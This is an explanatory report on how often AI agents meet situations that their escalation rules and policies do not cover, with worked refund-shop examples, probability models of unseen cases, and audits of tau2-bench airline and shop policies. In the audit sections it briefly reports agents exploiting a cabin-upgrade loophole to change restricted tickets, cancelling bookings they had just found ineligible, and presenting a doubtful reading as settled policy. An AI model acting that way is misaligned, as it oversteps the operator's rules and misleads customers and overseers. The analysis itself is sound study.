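# How often AI agents meet situations that no escalation rule anticipated

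## What it means for a situation to fall outside the rules

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as sending an email, changing a database record or paying out money, whereas a simple chatbot only writes replies. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads the photo of each receipt, picks out the vendor and the amount, and submits the claim. If the company's system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy.

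Besides letting the model decide when to pause, companies that deploy agents usually write *escalation rules*, which fix in advance when the agent must stop, ask or hand over to a human. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends two triggers: a limit on failed attempts, and a list of high-risk actions such as cancelling orders, authorising large refunds or making payments. In commercial products, businesses choose these rules on a settings page. A business that uses Fin, a customer-service agent, can have it hand over every conversation in which the order total exceeds a set value, and can add up to 100 instructions in ordinary language. According to Klaviyo's *How to configure escalation rules*, its customers can write up to 20 rules, which can trigger a handover but never prevent one. The escalation rules, the refund policy, the standing instructions and whatever else binds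 the agent make up its *rulebook*.

Rules are harder to write for an *open-ended deployment*, where nobody can list in advance the tasks, tools or circumstances the agent will meet. A refund desk open to the public is open-ended even though its job is narrow, because customers may describe any situation. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent "will often encounter things its plan didn't cover", but doesn't give a frequency. Measuring how often agents meet situations their rulebooks don't cover, and whether this happens less as people add rules, requires some care about what to count.

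### A refund agent with three rules

Suppose a shop lets an agent refund damaged or undelivered goods to the card that paid for them, and adds three escalation rules:

1. If a refund exceeds $200, ask a manager to approve it.
2. If you suspect fraud, pass the case to the fraud team and do not alert the customer.
3. If the customer asks for a person, connect them to a support representative at once.

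A *decision point* is any moment when the agent must act, refuse or escalate. The rules cover most decision points. For example, they let the agent approve a $40 claim for a broken mug and require it to send a $350 claim for a broken television to the manager. A *coverage gap* is a decision point where no rule applies (*silence*), the rules contradict each other (*conflict*), or the rules lead to a decision that the people who wrote them would reject (*misfire*).

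The rules are silent, for example, when a customer whose $60 parcel never arrived has closed the card used to pay for it and asks for the refund to go to a sister's account. None of the three rules applies, because the sum is small, there is no sign of fraud, and the customer is content to deal with a machine. The refund policy doesn't cover the request either, because it was written for cards that still work.

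Rules 2 and 3 conflict when the agent suspects a customer of claiming twice for the same lost parcel and that customer asks for a human. Rule 2 requires the agent to send the case quietly to the fraud team, but Rule 3 requires it to send the customer straight to a support representative.

A shop requires its AI agent to get approval for any refund over $200. The rule misfires when a small hotel returns thirty faulty lamps, which the shop's system records as thirty orders of $190 each. The agent pays all thirty refunds, $5,700 in total, without asking anyone, because no single refund exceeds $200. The agent followed a clear rule, but the manager who wrote it would have wanted to review the return.

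*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test transcript in which the rules were silent on a detail the agent needed. The refund policy required the agent to email its assigned supervisor about certain flagged customers, but it didn't include the supervisor's address. The agent asked the customer for it, and the customer reasonably replied that this was surely internal information.

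Vendors typically resolve conflicts between rules by ranking them. Fin applies only the first matching instruction in a priority order that the business sets. Ranking determines which rule applies, but the order is chosen before the case arises, so some conflicts become misfires. If the shop ranks rule 3 above rule 2, a fraudster can avoid the fraud team by asking for a person.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, warns that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation" and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. It adds that the constitution itself will probably prove "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory in certain cases". Anthropic prefers to train for judgement and keep firm rules few, and accepts that this makes the models' behaviour somewhat less predictable.

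Better drafting helps only up to a point. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the problem in 1958 with an invented rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. In the passage that Harvard's *Legal Theory* reproduces, Hart writes that general words have "a core of settled meaning" and around it a "penumbra of debatable cases". His later chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* calls this *open texture* and explains why more words cannot remove it. Rule-makers do not know every combination of facts that will come up, so they have not yet decided what they want in the cases they never pictured. They can fix a definition in advance, but the rule will then cover cases they would have wanted to exempt.

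"Suspected fraud" has borderline cases like this, such as a customer who wears a coat to one wedding and returns it as damaged. Even "asks for a person" can be unclear. Fin hands over at once when a customer clearly asks for a human, but only offers a handover when the customer types "agent" or "support" without making the meaning clear.

Vague words are only part of the trouble. Hart's opponent Lon Fuller argued, as Schauer recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. We can see the difficulty with the lamps without accepting a claim that strong. "Exceeds $200" is precise, so a shop that searched its rulebook for vague terms would not find that gap.

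### Failures that are not gaps

If the agent refunds $350 without asking the manager, it has broken a rule that covered the case, and another rule would not help. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a less obvious version, in which the user has approved the action and it looks right to the model, but it breaks company policy because of a fact the agent cannot see. Suppose the shop forbids refunds to accounts that the fraud team has frozen, but keeps the list of those accounts in a database the agent cannot open. The agent will eventually refund a frozen account. Since the rule already exists and the agent lacks only the list, the solution is to give it access to the database. Anthropic's hotel bill is another example, because the company had a cap that the agent didn't know about.

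Lack of skill is a separate problem. An agent that misreads a receipt and refunds $14 instead of $41 had all the rules it needed, and a better model would avoid the error under the same rules. Lack of skill can be hard to tell apart from silence in the rules. A resourceful employee would have found the supervisor's address somewhere, so that transcript could be classed as a lack of skill. It counts as silence because the policy left the step unspecified for anyone who had to follow it.

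When the $350 television goes to the manager, the rules have worked as intended. The *escalation rate*, the share of cases that reach a human for any reason, is therefore a poor measure of the number of gaps. If the shop lowers its limit from $200 to $50, escalations will jump even though the agent has met nothing new. Offering customers a handover also inflates the rate, because most accept one even when the agent could have solved the problem, according to Fin's *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it*.

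### Gaps that leave no trace

An agent that notices a gap in its rules can stop and report it. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a design for people and agents who share work, includes a command that lets an agent declare that it is abstaining and label the reason, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on its authority. The system records the abstention and opens an escalation. Frequent abstentions may be a sign to operators that their policies are unclear.

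The thirty lamps would produce no such record. They are an example of an *unrecognised gap*, a coverage gap that the agent does not notice and so carries on without escalating. The log would show thirty ordinary refunds and a satisfied customer. The payment to the sister's account would look equally ordinary if the agent made it without asking.

The usual monitoring tools do not help much here. Fin's reports sort escalated conversations by 15 possible reasons, and Fin advises businesses to have staff mark whether each handover needed a person. Both checks cover only conversations that reached a human.

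If gaps in the rules make up a share *g* of decision points, and the agent notices a share *r* of those gaps, an escalation log can reveal gaps at no more than *g* × *r* of decision points. Two noticed gaps per 1,000 decision points could mean that the rulebook has two gaps per 1,000 and the agent notices both, or that it has twenty and the agent notices one in ten. Changes in the logged count over time are also ambiguous, because a model that notices more gaps would raise the count even if the rules stayed the same.

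A catch-all rule such as "if in doubt, ask" helps whenever the agent notices that the other rules don't cover its situation. It doesn't help when the agent has no doubt, as with the lamps. A count of gaps should also ignore the catch-all, because otherwise a rulebook containing only that rule would seem nearly complete.

### Per action, per request or per customer

Suppose a reviewer reads the shop's entire log for one week and marks every gap, including those the agent missed. The log contains 8,000 actions, in 1,000 requests from 500 customers, and each action counts as one decision point. The reviewer marks 40 gaps. Thirty are the hotel's lamp refunds, all in the hotel's only request that week, which took 60 actions. The other ten are in ten separate requests from nine other customers.

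| What the reviewer counts | Whole week | Without the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that are gaps | 40 of 8,000 (0.50%) | 10 of 7,940 (0.13%) |
| Requests with at least one gap | 11 of 1,000 (1.1%) | 10 of 999 (1.0%) |
| Customers who met at least one gap | 10 of 500 (2.0%) | 9 of 499 (1.8%) |

The *gap rate* is the share of decision points that are coverage gaps, which is 0.5% here. A manager who wants to know how many customers encountered a coverage gap needs the 2% figure instead. One hotel quadrupled the gap rate but barely changed the other two figures, so any answer to "how often" has to specify the unit being counted.

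Longer tasks are also more likely to contain a gap. If gaps occurred independently with probability *p* at each action, a task of *n* actions would contain at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Realistic values of *n* come from *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), which analyses the log of a real purchasing process. The average case there has 6.34 events, the 99th percentile has 24 and the longest has 990. At *p* = 0.5%, the chance of at least one gap would be about 3% for the average case, 11% for the case with 24 events and 99% for the longest. These figures are rough because real gaps cluster, as the lamps do. Still, a rulebook that covers nearly all short tasks could leave a gap in most very long ones.

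*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of agent use, used two units of analysis. Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into sessions on the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, so it sampled single tool calls, each one use of an outside tool by an agent. Anthropic notes that this over-represents jobs with many calls. It could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own coding agent.

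### When a rule is worth writing

How often a gap comes up determines what to do about it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two ways of making law. A rule, such as a speed limit, has its content set before anyone acts, while a standard, such as "drive with due care", gets its content afterwards, when somebody judges the case. Rules typically take more work to write, and standards tend to take more work each time someone applies them. Writing a rule is therefore worthwhile when the same kind of case keeps coming back, and deciding on the spot is better when cases are rare and varied.

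Suppose a new rule for the shop takes ten hours to write and test, and saves a manager fifteen minutes per case. It must cover forty cases to save as much time as it took. If one customer a week has a closed card, that happens within a year, but if only one customer ever does, the shop has used ten hours to save fifteen minutes. So a new rule makes sense for forty gaps of one kind, but if all forty are different, the shop needs a human who can answer questions, even though the gap rate is the same. Kaplow's comparison assumes that somebody makes the decision on the spot. Nobody does when a gap goes unrecognised, so a written rule, if someone thinks to write it, is more valuable in those cases.

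To learn which position a real deployment is in, someone would have to review a sample of its decision points, escalated or not, and mark and sort the gaps, as the imaginary reviewer did. No direct count of this kind has turned up. The closest measure is what *The Stochastic Gap* calls blind-spot mass, the share of logged events in states that appear in the log fewer than a chosen number of times. It measures lack of experience, which is related to the lack of a rule but not the same. Closed cards could come up every week and still have no rule, while a $9,000 refund might come up once in ten years and have a good one. The evidence on gap rates is therefore indirect, and part of it comes from fields that dealt with unforeseen cases long before AI agents existed.

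## What probability theory predicts about situations not yet seen

When a team patches its agent's rulebook every time a case exposes a gap, how quickly the gaps run out depends heavily on how many kinds there are. The team can't tell that number from the current gap rate. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk on driverless cars at a NASA workshop, illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and engineers fix each kind of surprise after it first appears.

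Suppose a car meets one surprise per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each comes up once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing, which Koopman puts at about 25 round trips on every road in the world, then turns up each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each comes up once per 100 billion miles. The same testing then turns up about 1,000 surprises, nearly all different, so the engineers see only 1% of the kinds. They make ten times as many fixes as in the first case, but the car improves only to one surprise per 1.01 million miles.

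The world with 100,000 kinds has a *heavy tail*, meaning that many rare kinds of event together make up a substantial share of all events. Koopman suspected that real roads have a heavy tail too, although the slide proposing this has a question mark in its heading.

### How fast the unseen share shrinks

The same reasoning works for any mix of common and rare situations. Sort an agent's decision points into kinds, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the next one is of kind *i*. Suppose the rulebook starts empty and somebody adds a rule as soon as the agent meets a new kind. After *n* decision points, kind *i* still has no rule if it failed to come up *n* times in a row, which has probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*. The expected gap rate at the next decision point is therefore the sum, over all kinds, of

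*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*.

This is the expected *missing mass*. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) defines missing mass as the total probability of everything a sample has not yet contained. The definition applies equally to fish in a pond and words in a language. Any kinds that the rulebook already covers at launch drop out of the sum.

With 100 equally likely kinds, the missing mass is 0.99^*n*. It halves every 69 decision points, and after 1,000 it is below 0.005%.

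Kinds of situation are rarely equally likely. A common model is a power law, in which *p*ᵢ, the probability of the *i*-th most common kind, is proportional to *i*^(−*a*) for some number *a* above 1. If *a* = 2, the tenth most common kind is a hundredth as likely as the most common one. The closer *a* is to 1, the larger the share of the total probability that falls on rare kinds.

A rough argument shows what follows. After *n* decision points, the agent has probably met the kinds with probability above 1/*n* and missed most of the rest. Under a power law, the kinds above that line number about *n*^(1/*a*), and the remaining kinds have a total probability of about *n*^(1/*a* − 1). Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, give the exact constants, which yield these figures:

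| Decision points so far | 100 equal kinds: gap rate (rules) | *a* = 2: gap rate (rules) | *a* = 1.25: gap rate (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% (63) | 6.9% (13) | 43% (54) |
| 10,000 | about 0 (100) | 0.69% (138) | 17% (2,100) |
| 1,000,000 | about 0 (100) | 0.07% (1,380) | 6.8% (86,000) |

Halving the gap rate takes four times the experience and twice the rules when *a* = 2, but 32 times the experience and 16 times the rules when *a* = 1.25. The gap rate falls towards zero in every column, as it would for any fixed set of probabilities, because each kind of situation eventually occurs. But with *a* = 1.25, a team could write 86,000 rules and still have gaps at one decision point in fifteen.

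Most of those rules would also rarely be used. Gnedin and colleagues show that the share of kinds seen exactly once tends to 1/*a*, which is half when *a* = 2 and 80% when *a* = 1.25. Only about 9% of the kinds seen so far would have come up at least forty times, the number that made a rule worth writing at the refund shop, when *a* = 2, and only about 1% when *a* = 1.25.

### A limit that holds whatever the frequencies

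If the number of kinds is finite, the gap rate has a ceiling that doesn't depend on how common each kind is. This result comes from software engineering, where a *fault* is a mistake in a program and a *failure* is an occasion when the mistake shows. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) proved in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* that a program that starts with *N* faults has an average failure rate of at most *N*/(*eT*) after running for time *T*, where *e* is about 2.718.

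Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) give a short proof of this bound in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate *λ* and programmers remove it the first time it causes one. The chance that it is still there at time *T* is *e*^(−*λT*), so on average it contributes *λe*^(−*λT*) to the failure rate. A frequent fault has almost certainly been removed by then, and a very rare one adds little to the failure rate. The contribution is largest at *λ* = 1/*T*, where it equals 1/(*eT*), so *N* faults contribute at most *N*/(*eT*).

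*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) derives the same limit for separate test runs instead of continuous time. Each fault then contributes *λ*(1 − *λ*)^*T*, the same term as in the missing-mass formula, so the limit also applies to rulebooks. If 1,000 kinds of situation fall outside the shop's rules, the expected gap rate is below 0.37% after 100,000 decision points, or about three months at 8,000 a week.

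The guarantee that testing provides depends on *N*, the number of kinds of surprise, which someone has to estimate. In Koopman's example with 100 kinds, a billion miles of testing guarantees an average of no more than one surprise per 27 million miles. With 100,000 kinds, the guarantee is one per 27,000 miles, which is useless because the car did far better than that before any testing. If the number of kinds is unlimited, there is no guarantee.

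### How rare software faults turned out to be

The best-known data on this come from a 1984 study by Edward Adams of IBM, which used faults that customers had reported between 1975 and 1980 (Ladkin, 2005, *Taking Software Seriously*). *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints the figures for nine major products. The figures group the faults by the average time before a given fault would cause a failure for a typical user.

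| Average wait for one failure | Share of faults | Share of failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1,580 or 5,000 years | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| 158 or 500 years | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 or 50 years | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| 1.58 or 5 years | 1.4% | 53.7% |

A third of the faults were in the 5,000-year group, and that share hardly varied between products. IBM learned of such faults only because its customers together ran the software for a very long time.

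People often cite these figures as a warning about rare faults, and they do show that most fixes achieve little. But the many rare faults together caused relatively few of the failures, so this tail was long without being heavy in the sense that matters here. The shares in the full data imply that if IBM had fixed every fault the first time it appeared, the failure rate would have dropped to 38% of its original level after ten years of combined use, 12% after a hundred years and 2.4% after a thousand. The table omits even rarer faults, because customers could report only those that had already appeared.

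Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cite earlier research suggesting that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Its tail eventually thins out faster than any power law, and they derive a less pessimistic limit for this distribution.

A second example is the testing of a military-style command and control system, which Littlewood and Strigini (1993) followed from the 40th failure to the 130th in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Programmers attempted a fix after each failure. Total running time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. That is close to what a power law with *a* = 2 would give. This is a single program,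 but Littlewood and Strigini say they consistently saw the same diminishing returns in their work.

Neither dataset shows what *a* would be for an AI agent. A program accepts a limited range of inputs, while an agent at an open refund desk must handle whatever customers write. All these calculations rest on assumptions that may not hold in a real deployment.

### Rules that cover more than one kind

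The analysis so far is too pessimistic if people write general rules, because it assumes that each patch covers only one kind of situation. Suppose each fix in Koopman's world with 100,000 kinds of surprise covered 1,000 kinds. There would then be 100 groups, each turning up once per 100 million miles, and the engineers would be in the same position as in the world with 100 kinds. Koopman's post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* recommends using the unusual situations seen on the road to work out whole classes of them, but warns that a heavy tail could still defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing.

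The gain is smaller under a power law. If each rule covers ten similarly frequent kinds of situation, the gap rate falls as much as it would if the deployment had ten times the experience. That divides the gap rate by 3.2 when *a* = 2, but by only 1.6 when *a* = 1.25. A larger reduction would require rules that become broader as the situations become rarer.

Combinations can produce far too many possible failures to fix one at a time. The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives the example of a car with 100 subsystems in which any six can interact to cause a problem, which makes 100^6, or a trillion, places where something could go wrong. A commenter replies that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that real cars fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. The objection is fair because the formula depends on the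 probabilities, not on how many failures can be imagined.

Still, ordinary things do combine in ways that change what an agent should do. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (Koopman, 2026) compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. At the fixed sign, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. At the worker's sign, it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Separate rules for stop signs and pedestrians would not settle either case.

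Broad rules are also more likely to escalate cases that don't need it. The shop could catch the hotel's thirty lamps with a rule that sends a customer's refunds to a manager once they total $200 in a week. But if a wedding planner's five small parcels went missing, the same rule would delay refunds that the manager might have been happy to leave to the agent.

A capable model can generalise without a written rule. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, note that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and suggest that better reasoning could let cars cope with events missing from their training data. Whether this closes coverage gaps depends on what generalises. A commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* expects a system that generalises well to handle rare cases, but concedes that its skills might carry over to new situations when its grasp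 of what people want does not. Such an agent would process the sister's refund correctly whether or not the shop wanted it paid.

### Patches that fail or arrive late

The formula also assumes that someone notices each gap the first time it occurs and writes a rule that works. Bishop and Bloomfield allow for slower repairs by letting *d* be the number of failures that occur before a fault is gone, which changes the limit to *Nd*/(*eT*). For an agent that notices a share *r* of its gaps, *d* is 1/*r*. If it notices one in ten, the team needs ten times the experience to get the same guarantee. If the agent never notices a certain kind of gap, as with the lamps, and nobody reviews its ordinary refunds, more experience will not remove that kind.

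Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced software failures to their origins and found that attempts to fix other failures had caused most of them. If fixes introduce more than half of all faults, programmers end up with more than twice as many faults to fix as the program had at the start. Littlewood and Strigini add that there is no limit to how much damage one bad fix can do, and that running the software for a long time without trouble seems to be the only way to become confident in a fix. A new escalation rule can do similar damage by conflicting with an old one. A business that writes all 100 of the instructions Fin allows has 4,950 pairs of instructions that might conflict.

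Teams that retrain a model instead of writing a rule may also need many examples, whereas a person can write a rule after a single case. Liu and Feng prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if only one training example in a million is relevant, the variance of the random error in each training step is at least a million times what it would be if the irrelevant examples were ignored. Koopman warns that retraining may fail for driverless cars, and recent attempts on the road support this warning.

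Liu and Feng conclude that the main problem is rarity, and that it isn't essential whether the distribution is long-tailed. That seems right for teaching a model to handle one kind of event, but it is wrong for predicting how much patching will achieve. Surprises start out equally rare in Koopman's two worlds, yet a billion miles of testing nearly eliminates them in one and barely reduces them in the other.

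### New tools and tasks

The gap rate never reaches zero in a deployment that keeps changing. Suppose the shop meets 100 equally common kinds of situation, and each lasts for 10,000 decision points on average before a new one replaces it, perhaps because the shop accepts a new payment method or a courier changes its tracking codes. A new kind then appears about every 100 decision points, and the agent takes about 100 decision points to meet it. At any moment, roughly one kind in 100 has no rule, so the gap rate settles at about 1% however long the team keeps adding rules.

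More generally, if each kind has a chance *δ* at every decision point of being replaced by a new, equally common kind, the gap rate settles at the sum of *p*ᵢ*δ*/(*p*ᵢ + *δ*). At the same pace of change, this floor is about 1.2% for a power law with *a* = 2 and about 20% with *a* = 1.25. The team can lower the floor by writing rules for a new tool before the agent starts using it, but the formula doesn't account for this.

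Failures can also become more common when the frequencies of familiar situations shift. Bishop gives the example of a small program with a shared opening and two branches of equal length. Testers send 99% of their runs down one branch and 1% down the other, but users split evenly between the two. The limit on the failure rate rises 17-fold, because testing had little chance to reveal faults in the rarely tested branch. A shop whose agent learned its rules from individual shoppers would take a similar risk if it started selling to hotels.

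Bishop also compares the limit with the field record of a commercial remote-controlled switch. Reliability improved, then dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use, possibly because the makers had moved from field trials to full operation. The original limit eventually applies again if usage then stays stable and repairs continue, but an open-ended deployment may not stay stable for long enough.

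### Bursts and growing volume

Gaps also come in clusters, as the lamps did. If decision points come in runs of thirty of the same kind, 30,000 of them contain only about 1,000 independent chances to meet something new. With *a* = 2, the gap rate would then be about 5.5 times what the formula gives for 30,000 independent decision points.

Bursts also strain the people who answer escalations. Koopman worries about a power cut that confuses many robotaxis at once, when a company may not have enough remote staff to help them all. A payment provider that changes its error messages overnight could likewise confuse a thousand refund agents at once. A company could not tell from its yearly total of gaps how many people it needs during a burst.

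Even without bursts, a growing deployment can have more gaps every month while its gap rate falls. Suppose the number of decision points doubles each month. With *a* = 2, the gap rate falls by 29% a month, but the number of gaps rises by 41%. With *a* = 1.25, the rate falls by 13% and the number rises by 74%. A manager who watches the rate would think the rulebook was improving, even though staff would have more gaps to handle every month. Koopman makes this point about robotaxis, whose operators keep adding vehicles and cities. Each new city also brings its own habits and events, so the missing mass can rise as mileage grows.

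### How much is enough

Koopman argues in a 2026 essay that driverless-car companies have spent tens of billions of dollars learning that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. Koopman defines an edge case as anything too thinly represented in the training data, even if it looks ordinary to a person. Koopman says that companies can achieve safety without catching every edge case, as long as they catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. Koopman thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

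*What's Hard About Long Tails?* is more pessimistic. It describes an insurer that prevents every type of fire it has already paid for and still goes bankrupt, because the rarest fires cost the most. One commenter answers that a product becomes useful once its failure rate drops below some threshold, and that fixing problems as they arise can get it there. The commenter notes that big technology companies build valuable software this way. The essayist replies that their software is full of bugs, which is tolerable only because the bugs rarely kill anyone.

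Both positions are reasonable for different deployments, because the gap rate doesn't measure how much each gap costs. A refund agent that mishandles one odd $60 request in a thousand is a nuisance. Another example in the discussion is Knight Capital, once the largest high-frequency trader in US shares. In August 2012, somebody accidentally let a test program send random orders to the real market. The firm fixed the problem in about 45 minutes but did not survive the losses.

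If a gap rate below some threshold is acceptable, whether patching can reach it in practice depends on the shape of the tail. With *a* = 2, an agent that starts with no rules gets its gap rate down to 1% after about 4,800 decision points, less than a week's work at the refund shop. With *a* = 1.25, it needs 15 billion, which would take the shop about 36,000 years. A team facing the second case has to keep people available for the situations it will never patch, and Koopman says that robotaxi companies already do this with their remote assistants. This works only if the car can detect when it needs help. Koopman considers that problem far from solved, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they have not been trained for.

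## Audits of written rulebooks under test conditions

A researcher can find some of the kinds of situations a rulebook misses by reading it clause by clause, though nobody can list them all. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) does this for the airline and online shop customer-service policies in tau2-bench, a popular test for AI agents. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a request, and the agent must handle the request using a written policy and a set of software tools. The benchmark then compares the agent's actions with an answer key.

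An answer key works only if the policy allows one right answer. Cao searched for *loopholes*, places where a competent agent could use the policy's text to justify more than one action.

### Four questions for each clause

Cao checked whether each clause covered the scenario, dealt with edge cases such as a change that costs nothing, combined clearly with the other clauses that applied, and stated every assumption it depended on. Any clause that failed one of these checks became a candidate.

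Cao then checked 1,968 test runs, in which GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted every task four times. When an agent failed a task, Cao attributed the failure to a loophole only if the agent had relied on a particular clause, that clause was unclear or didn't address the situation, and a competent human employee could have defended the same decision.

The audit uses five categories. The counts below come from its catalogue of both policies.

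| Kind of loophole | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap: no clause covers the situation | The agent may not modify a cheap ticket, but may it cancel the ticket and book a new one? | 4 |
| Silent on an edge: a clause covers the topic but not a boundary case | Must the customer give a payment method when a change costs nothing? | 6 |
| Implicit precondition: a rule depends on something the policy never defines | When do "the last 24 hours" begin? | 4 |
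| Compositional ambiguity: each rule is clear, but may the agent apply one after the other? | May a passenger upgrade a ticket to make it changeable? | 3 |
| Conflicting clauses: two clear rules contradict each other | None | 0 |

Of these 17 loopholes, 15 are in the airline policy and 2 are in the shop's. Cao found all of them from the text alone. The test runs confirmed five, all in the airline policy. These affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks, while no loopholes affected the shop's 114 tasks. The airline policy also contained one apparent conflict, about insurance, but Cao excluded it because the answer key for that task was wrong however the policy is read.

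Most of these loopholes are silences. The count leaves out most misfires because it includes only clauses with at least two defensible readings, and a rule that misfires may have only one.

One of the loopholes is in the airline's escalation rule, which requires the agent to transfer the customer to a human if it cannot handle the request. It is unclear whether this includes requests the agent could carry out but isn't allowed to. No task tested this ambiguity.

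### Upgrading the cabin to change the flight

The airline doesn't let passengers change basic economy flights, but passengers in higher cabins can change theirs. It also lets every passenger, including those in basic economy, change cabin "without changing the flights". A basic economy passenger might therefore pay to upgrade and then change the flight. The policy doesn't make clear whether the ticket still counts as basic economy after the upgrade, and so whether this is allowed.

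Two tasks depend on the answer to this question. In task 32, a customer wants to replace a connecting flight with a nonstop one and is willing to upgrade. According to the answer key, the agent should upgrade the ticket and then change the flight. In task 45, a customer with a family emergency asks for a refund and then for a later flight. According to the key, the agent should refuse.

In task 32, GPT-5 and Mistral treated the upgrade as a legitimate way to make the ticket changeable. Kimi declined, reasoning that the restriction would still apply after an upgrade. But in task 45, Kimi itself once suggested the upgrade, as did GPT-5. Mistral never suggested it there, but failed three of its four attempts by breaking rules that covered the situation. Each time, it stated a restriction correctly and then acted against it, for example by cancelling a booking it had just found ineligible.

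Failing scores don't always reflect a different reading of the policy. In task 32, each model once changed the cabin and the flight in a single step. This produced the result in the answer key but scored zero because the key listed two steps.

Another clause lets the agent offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In one task, GPT-5 took this to mean that a customer who keeps the booking gets nothing, and told the customer so as if it were settled policy. In a similar task, it once changed the customer's flights so that it could issue a $150 certificate. The answer key included the same certificate but left the flights unchanged. Neither run would have alerted the airline that the clause was unclear, so in a real deployment both gaps would probably have gone unrecognised.

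Agents succeeded in 37% of attempts at the seven affected tasks and 51% of attempts at the others. GPT-5, the strongest model, dropped the most, from 65% on the other tasks to 32% on the affected ones, while the other two models lost about five percentage points each. Cao argues that if the affected tasks were just harder, the strongest model would have dropped least, so unclear policy must be the cause. That is reasonable, but seven tasks are very few, and some failures had other causes. In one affected task, tool errors or missing data ended all four of Kimi's attempts before it reached the unclear clause.

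### Why the shop's gaps did no damage

The shop's policy lets the agent modify an order only once, but doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts or whether a customer can cancel or return a modified order. Neither gap affected the tests, because the shop's software settles both questions. Once the agent modifies an order, it is no longer "pending", and the tools reject further changes.

Cao counts 32 policy checks in the shop's tools and 18 in the airline's. The airline agent's policy includes a warning that the booking system does not check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation. The agent can also keep changing a reservation after each edit, so it can combine steps that the policy allows only separately. Cao suggests that gaps cause trouble when a policy is too complicated for software to enforce. But the airline has both the more complicated policy and the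 looser tools, so this comparison cannot show how much each contributes.

Blocking an action in software doesn't guarantee the result the shop would want. If a customer swaps one item and then decides to cancel the whole order, the tools refuse the cancellation. A manager might well have agreed to it, in which case the software has wrongly refused a request that the rulebook didn't cover.

### Fixing the tasks but not the policy

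The benchmark's makers later revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks for a new version, tau3-bench, including all seven that Cao flagged. If the two selections were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1.6%. They were probably related, because auditors and makers both notice tasks that agents keep failing.

The makers changed customers' instructions and answer keys but left both policies unchanged. In task 32, the customer now asks the agent to upgrade the ticket and then change the flight, and the agent should agree. In task 45, the customer now refuses any upgrade, and the agent should not change the flight. Cao describes these as opposite answers to the same question, since upgrading to allow the change is correct in one task and wrong in the other.

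Both answers could come from a single rule that lets the agent use the upgrade route only if the customer asks for it. Cao proposes adding a sentence that states this rule. Without it, the same problem will arise with the next customer who would gladly upgrade but hasn't thought of it.

There is some evidence that rewording a policy works. Anthropic saw its model Claude Opus 4.5 use the same upgrade route in testing, according to the company report quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*. The model stopped using it when the policy explained that the airline wanted to prevent every way of modifying such a ticket. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* reports that Anthropic also pointed to the behaviour when promoting the model's skill as an agent, so not everyone would call it a fault.

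### Clear rules with the wrong result

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, examined the same two policies but counted a gap wherever the written policy and the organisation's real requirements would lead to different decisions. That definition includes misfires. They started with tasks that four leading models kept failing and compared the policy with the answer key, which they took to represent what the organisation wanted. They found three classes of gap:

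- **Ambiguous scope.** The airline's insurance covers cancellations for "health or weather reasons", but the key also accepts other reasons.
- **Missing exception.** The shop exchanges an item only for a different version of the same product, so a customer whose chair arrives broken cannot get the same chair again.
- **False dependency.** The airline compensates passengers for a delay only if they want to change or cancel, although the delay is just as inconvenient for those who keep their booking.

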